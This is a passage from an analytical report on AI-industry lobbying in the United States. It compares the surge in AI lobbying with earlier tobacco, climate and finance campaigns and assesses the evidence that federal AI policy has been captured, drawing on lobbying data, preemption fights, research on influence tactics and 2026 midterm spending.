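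Google's lobbying spending rose from $80,000 in 2003 to about $18 million in 2012. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The FTC closed the case in January 2013 without suing, although some of its staff had recommended a lawsuit over other practices. Critics said lobbying had influenced the decision, but the agency's economists had advised against a suit, which could also explain it. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

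In 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills to restrict the largest technology companies, both with bipartisan support. One would have stopped the companies from favouring their own products on their platforms, and the other would have loosened Apple's and Google's control of app stores. The companies and their trade groups campaigned hard against both bills, and neither got a vote in the full Senate. Lobbying probably contributed, but some Democrats also feared that the first bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful content.

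### How the surges compare with AI

The table compares the surges. Dollar amounts are in 2025 prices, adjusted using the consumer price index. The money column mixes several kinds of total, so it shows only their rough scale.

| | Clients | Lobbyists | Money, in 2025 dollars | Share of all federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1998 | 9 (first half) | 192 (first half) | about $130 million, all issues | 4.7% of spending |
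| Climate, 2008 | over 770 | about 2,340 | over $130 million, climate only (estimate) | 15% of lobbyists |
| Climate, 2009–10 | about 1,150 (mid-2009) | – | over $1 billion, Waxman–Markey bill | 14% of spending |
| Finance, 2009 to March 2010 | over 850 | over 3,000 | over $1.9 billion, all issues | roughly 25% of lobbyists |
| Google, 2012 | 1 | – | about $25 million, all issues | – |
| AI, 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | almost $130 million, AI-related fees to lobbying firms | 26% of lobbyists; 2.5% of spending |

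The last percentage uses Bloomberg Government's total of $5.3 billion for federal lobbying in 2025. That percentage is probably too low, because the fees exclude spending on companies' own lobbyists.

The surge in AI lobbyists is similar in scale to the earlier surges over climate and finance, although Tanglis and O'Grady call it unprecedented. Climate lobbying had more clients by mid-2009 than AI lobbying had in all of 2025, and the share of lobbyists working on financial reform was similar to the share working on AI. Tobacco lobbying was much more concentrated. Nine companies and trade groups spent about as much in 1998, adjusted for inflation, as AI clients paid outside firms for AI-related work in 2025.

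Lobbying tends to rise when new rules are likely, and AI fits this pattern. Drug companies' lobbying peaked at $318 million in 2009, the year before the Affordable Care Act became law, according to *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry*. POGO noted that AI companies' spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026 as they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. But AI lobbying has grown for more than three years without one decisive bill, so it is less likely to collapse after a single vote, as tobacco lobbying did, and more likely to persist, as finance lobbying did after 2010.

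The AI campaign also resembles earlier ones in its use of new trade groups and former officials. Coal companies, railroads and power companies launched the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity weeks before the Senate voted on a climate bill in June 2008, and the group spent $9.95 million on lobbying that year. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and ExxonMobil, was launched in November 2025 with a former senator and a former representative as its chairs. Tanglis and O'Grady found three former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, two of them former chairs, working for or advising companies with an interest in data centres.

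AI lobbying has a wider range of clients than tobacco lobbying did. Hospitals, retailers and banks lobby on AI largely because they use it, and their interests can conflict with those of the companies that sell it. Cigarette makers had no comparable group of business customers. Climate lobbying was more similar to AI lobbying in this respect, as it also drew clients from nearly every sector.

The AI labs also disagree about regulation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, while technology trade groups opposed it. Companies in earlier industries were split too. General Electric favoured a cap on emissions, while the US Chamber of Commerce, to which it belonged, campaigned against the 2008 bill. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, though some of its rivals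 opposed it.

AI labs' public warnings have no close parallel in the earlier cases. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while tobacco executives spent decades denying that their product was dangerous. But a company that accepts the danger may still oppose a particular remedy. The clean coal coalition said it supported mandatory federal limits on emissions, but it opposed the 2008 bill because the bill "went a little too far a little too fast".

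### Manufactured doubt

The best-documented tobacco tactic was funding research. In 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. They promised to cooperate with public health experts and set up a committee to fund research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the funding worked. By 1986 the committee's successor could claim $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects and rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies then cited the grants in court as evidence of social responsibility. AI companies could expand similar funding without adding to OpenSecrets' count of AI clients, since such spending mostly falls outside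 the LDA.

Abdalla and Abdalla see similarities between tobacco companies and the technology companies that fund AI research. They found that all but one of the ethics and fairness workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. These ties could affect which questions researchers ask, but they are not evidence that anyone suppressed a finding. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, but they point out that the tobacco companies' intentions are known only because of litigation.

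Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries delayed regulation in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by insisting that the evidence was not yet good enough. They see a similar argument in calls for "evidence-based AI policy", and note that one prominent article making this case had 17 authors, five of whom had commercial ties that the article did not disclose.

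Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as an agent of industry. The tobacco comparison is weakest here, because tobacco companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer while publicly disputing it, whereas much about the risks of advanced AI is uncertain even to experts with no stake in the industry. A request for evidence may therefore be sincere, but it can still cause harmful delay if companies hold the relevant information and nobody can make them share it. For this reason, the researchers propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence about AI's risks, so that regulators do not have to wait for lawsuits to uncover it.

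## Whether the rise in lobbying shows that AI policy has been captured

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their figures cannot establish this alone. For the surge to have captured federal AI policy, five things would have to be true:

1. AI lobbyists mostly represent business.
2. Their clients want weaker rules.
3. The clients got weaker rules, or no rules.
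4. Lobbying helped to bring this about.
5. The public is worse off as a result.

### What the lobbyists' clients want

Lobbyists mostly represent business. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of lobbyist–client pairs in 2025 and made up 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists. Non-profits can also have commercial ties. Cheng and Tanglis note that the Mayo Clinic, one of only five non-corporate clients in the top 50 in 2023, signed a deal that year to test Google's medical AI.

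Lobbying reports list topics but seldom positions, so it is harder to find out what these clients want. TIME reported in 2024 that AI companies that supported regulation in public often pressed congressional offices for lighter or voluntary rules in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cite this reporting in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. A company can therefore endorse a rule while an association it helps fund opposes it.

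The clearest common demand is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. It was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The AI labs differ even on this. Energy Daily describes blocking state laws as the industry's top legislative priority and reports that OpenAI is pushing for it, while Anthropic has promoted AI safety and tighter regulation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls, according to Axios.

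Many trade associations and some large companies want weaker rules, but this may not be true of all 5,016 corporate pairs in Public Citizen's count for 2025, which also covers the record industry.

### Two opposite charges of capture

Public Citizen accuses the industry of blocking rules, while other critics accuse the leading AI labs of seeking rules that would burden their rivals. The second accusation is closer to Stigler's original idea of capture.

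David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, makes the second charge against Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that he called a plan by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposed a law requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

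The reasoning is that a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "raising their rivals' costs". It also warns that sincere campaigners can help companies do this by persuading lawmakers that a new technology needs controls, which industry lobbyists can then shape to suit their clients.

Some evidence weighs against this charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, although large ones have often exploited existing rules. Only three of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said in early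 2024 that AI developers had no reason to seek such protection because they had yet to succeed commercially, which is no longer true. A former congressional staffer described a more plausible motive: large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

Anthropic had faced the opposite complaint a month before Amodei's proposal. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite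 the wording on state laws.

The two charges could both be true, because a moderate federal law that overrode stricter state laws could spare a leading lab some costs and still burden a smaller lab trying to catch up. But both charges concern proposals that Congress has not enacted, so they are at most evidence of attempted capture.

### What the industry got

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

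The executive branch has also dropped some requirements. Under an order President Biden issued in October 2023, the Commerce Department began requiring safety test results from developers whose models raised national security concerns. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order directing the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

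Trump acted alone after Congress had twice failed to override state laws. Republicans had put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), but this attempt also failed.

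California and New York enacted the country's strictest safety requirements for AI developers in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Opponents of regulation won concessions in the states as well. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after strong opposition from industry. New York's governor signed the state's AI law only after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties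 group, said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

As of December 2026, no general federal statute overrides state AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC argues that the commission lacks the power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that no court had settled the question by the end of November.

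The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of advanced AI. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The original version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. In November Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones, and Democrats will control the House from January.

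The industry's record is therefore mixed. Companies that oppose federal rules have so far avoided a comprehensive law, but those that want Congress to override state AI laws have not succeeded.

### Whether lobbying was the cause

Government activity attracts lobbyists, so lobbying can be a response to policy as well as a cause of it. Cheng and Tanglis counted 323 lobbyist–client pairs that reported lobbying the White House on AI in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 in the fourth, a rise of 188 percent. They name Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October, as one reason for the increase.

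The timing is not conclusive. Lobbying of the White House on AI rose in every quarter of 2023, and the total number of clients lobbying on AI had already more than doubled by the third quarter. Some lobbyists may have been trying to shape the executive order before its release. Even so, the order was one of the strongest federal measures on AI to date, and the White House issued it in the middle of the lobbying surge. That does not fit well with the idea that more lobbying simply means less regulation.

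In "Drawing Lobbyists to Washington" (2005), Beth Leech and colleagues used disclosure reports from the late 1990s to compare lobbying across many policy areas. They found more lobbying in areas where the government was more active, for example where Congress held more hearings. If the same pattern holds for AI, lobbying would have risen once Congress and the White House took up the subject, whether or not the lobbyists achieved anything.

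*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues through Congress and federal agencies for up to four years. Each side's resources did little to predict which side won, partly because wealthy organisations often lobbied on both sides. The best predictor was the existing policy, which remained in place in about 60 percent of cases.

AI policy fits these findings fairly well. Opponents of a federal AI law need only prevent change, and they have mostly succeeded. Supporters of preemption need Congress to act, and they have failed despite ample resources. But blocking action is itself a win, and often the one a company is paying for, and existing policy may reflect earlier lobbying. Baumgartner's results therefore don't rule out capture, but inaction by Congress is weak evidence of a lobby's power, since Congress fails to act on most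 issues.

The deadlock over AI may have other causes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios' *AI+ Government* that Congress has "limited bandwidth" and that AI has become a catch-all for disputes about jobs, national security and children's safety online.

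Supporters of regulation have also opposed bills they consider too weak. Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from a June 2026 draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also put Trahan at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterm elections.

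Public Citizen blamed the preemption push of late 2025 on more than $1.1 billion in political spending by large technology companies. The spending may well have encouraged Trump and Republican leaders, but it did not win over Congress, and Trump also had other reasons to sympathize with the industry. A study like Meng and Rode's, which estimated how much lobbying changed the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chances of passing, would be much stronger evidence than a spending total.

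### Whether the public lost

Experts disagree about what the public interest in AI regulation is. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some interviewees also mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty, which can conflict with preventing harm.

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that AI is already harming children, the energy grid and the job market, and they cite years of polls in which most people wanted regulation. But the harm done by inaction depends on which law Congress would otherwise have passed, and general support for regulation doesn't show which law that would have been. The largest technology companies might also have shaped that law to suit themselves, as Dickinson warns.

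The case for capture is stronger where a government removed a particular safeguard, as when Trump revoked Biden's order and Colorado dropped its testing requirements. A critic would still need to show that the safeguard had protected people, or would have, and that industry pressure led to its removal.

### Studies that look for capture directly

Some researchers have looked for capture without relying on lobbying totals. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked which means of industry influence mattered most in AI policy. The table lists the most common answers.

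| Means of influence | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate toward certain problems or arguments, such as an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, social events and other direct contact, including lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or publicising only favourable ones |
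| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

Of these tactics, only advocacy would normally appear in lobbying reports, and much of it would be left out. The interviewees were more worried about weak regulation than about rules that protect large companies from competition, but most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before Trump returned to office, so they are weak evidence about policy since then. The counts also measure how many interviewees thought a tactic was important, not how well it works.

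In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The most common argument against regulation in these articles was that it stifles innovation.

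The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose and labelled the articles. They took 25 articles from a collection they had assembled on capture and 75 from Reuters coverage of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

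Many of the 249 instances would also not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company can exaggerate what its product does or break a privacy law without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The study is more useful as a list of tactics to investigate than as a measure of capture.

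Companies could also use public comments to swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, a tactic known as information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many.

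The researchers find little sign of information capture through public comments alone. But a citation count is an imperfect test, since an AI lab's main advantage is unpublished knowledge of its own systems, and it can make claims based on that knowledge without citing anything. Trade associations also cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

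The study also did not examine whether the comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on this question, which had mixed findings. Some studies found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

### Election spending

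Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for the 2026 midterms, but these donors did not all want the same policies. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

The opponents of regulation got poor results. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs together and looked at the twelve competitive races with a known winner the day after the vote. The super PACs backed the losing side in nine of them, and spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides across the twelve. Their overall success rate was much higher only because most of the races they entered were for safe seats.

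The AI super PACs also lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some of these candidates would probably have lost anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress, but the industry's unpopularity was part of the problem. Voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the super PACs had already changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

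Election spending can influence politicians even when the candidates it supports lose. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, the threat of spending has changed policy, but election results and lobbying reports would not show why the bill was dropped.
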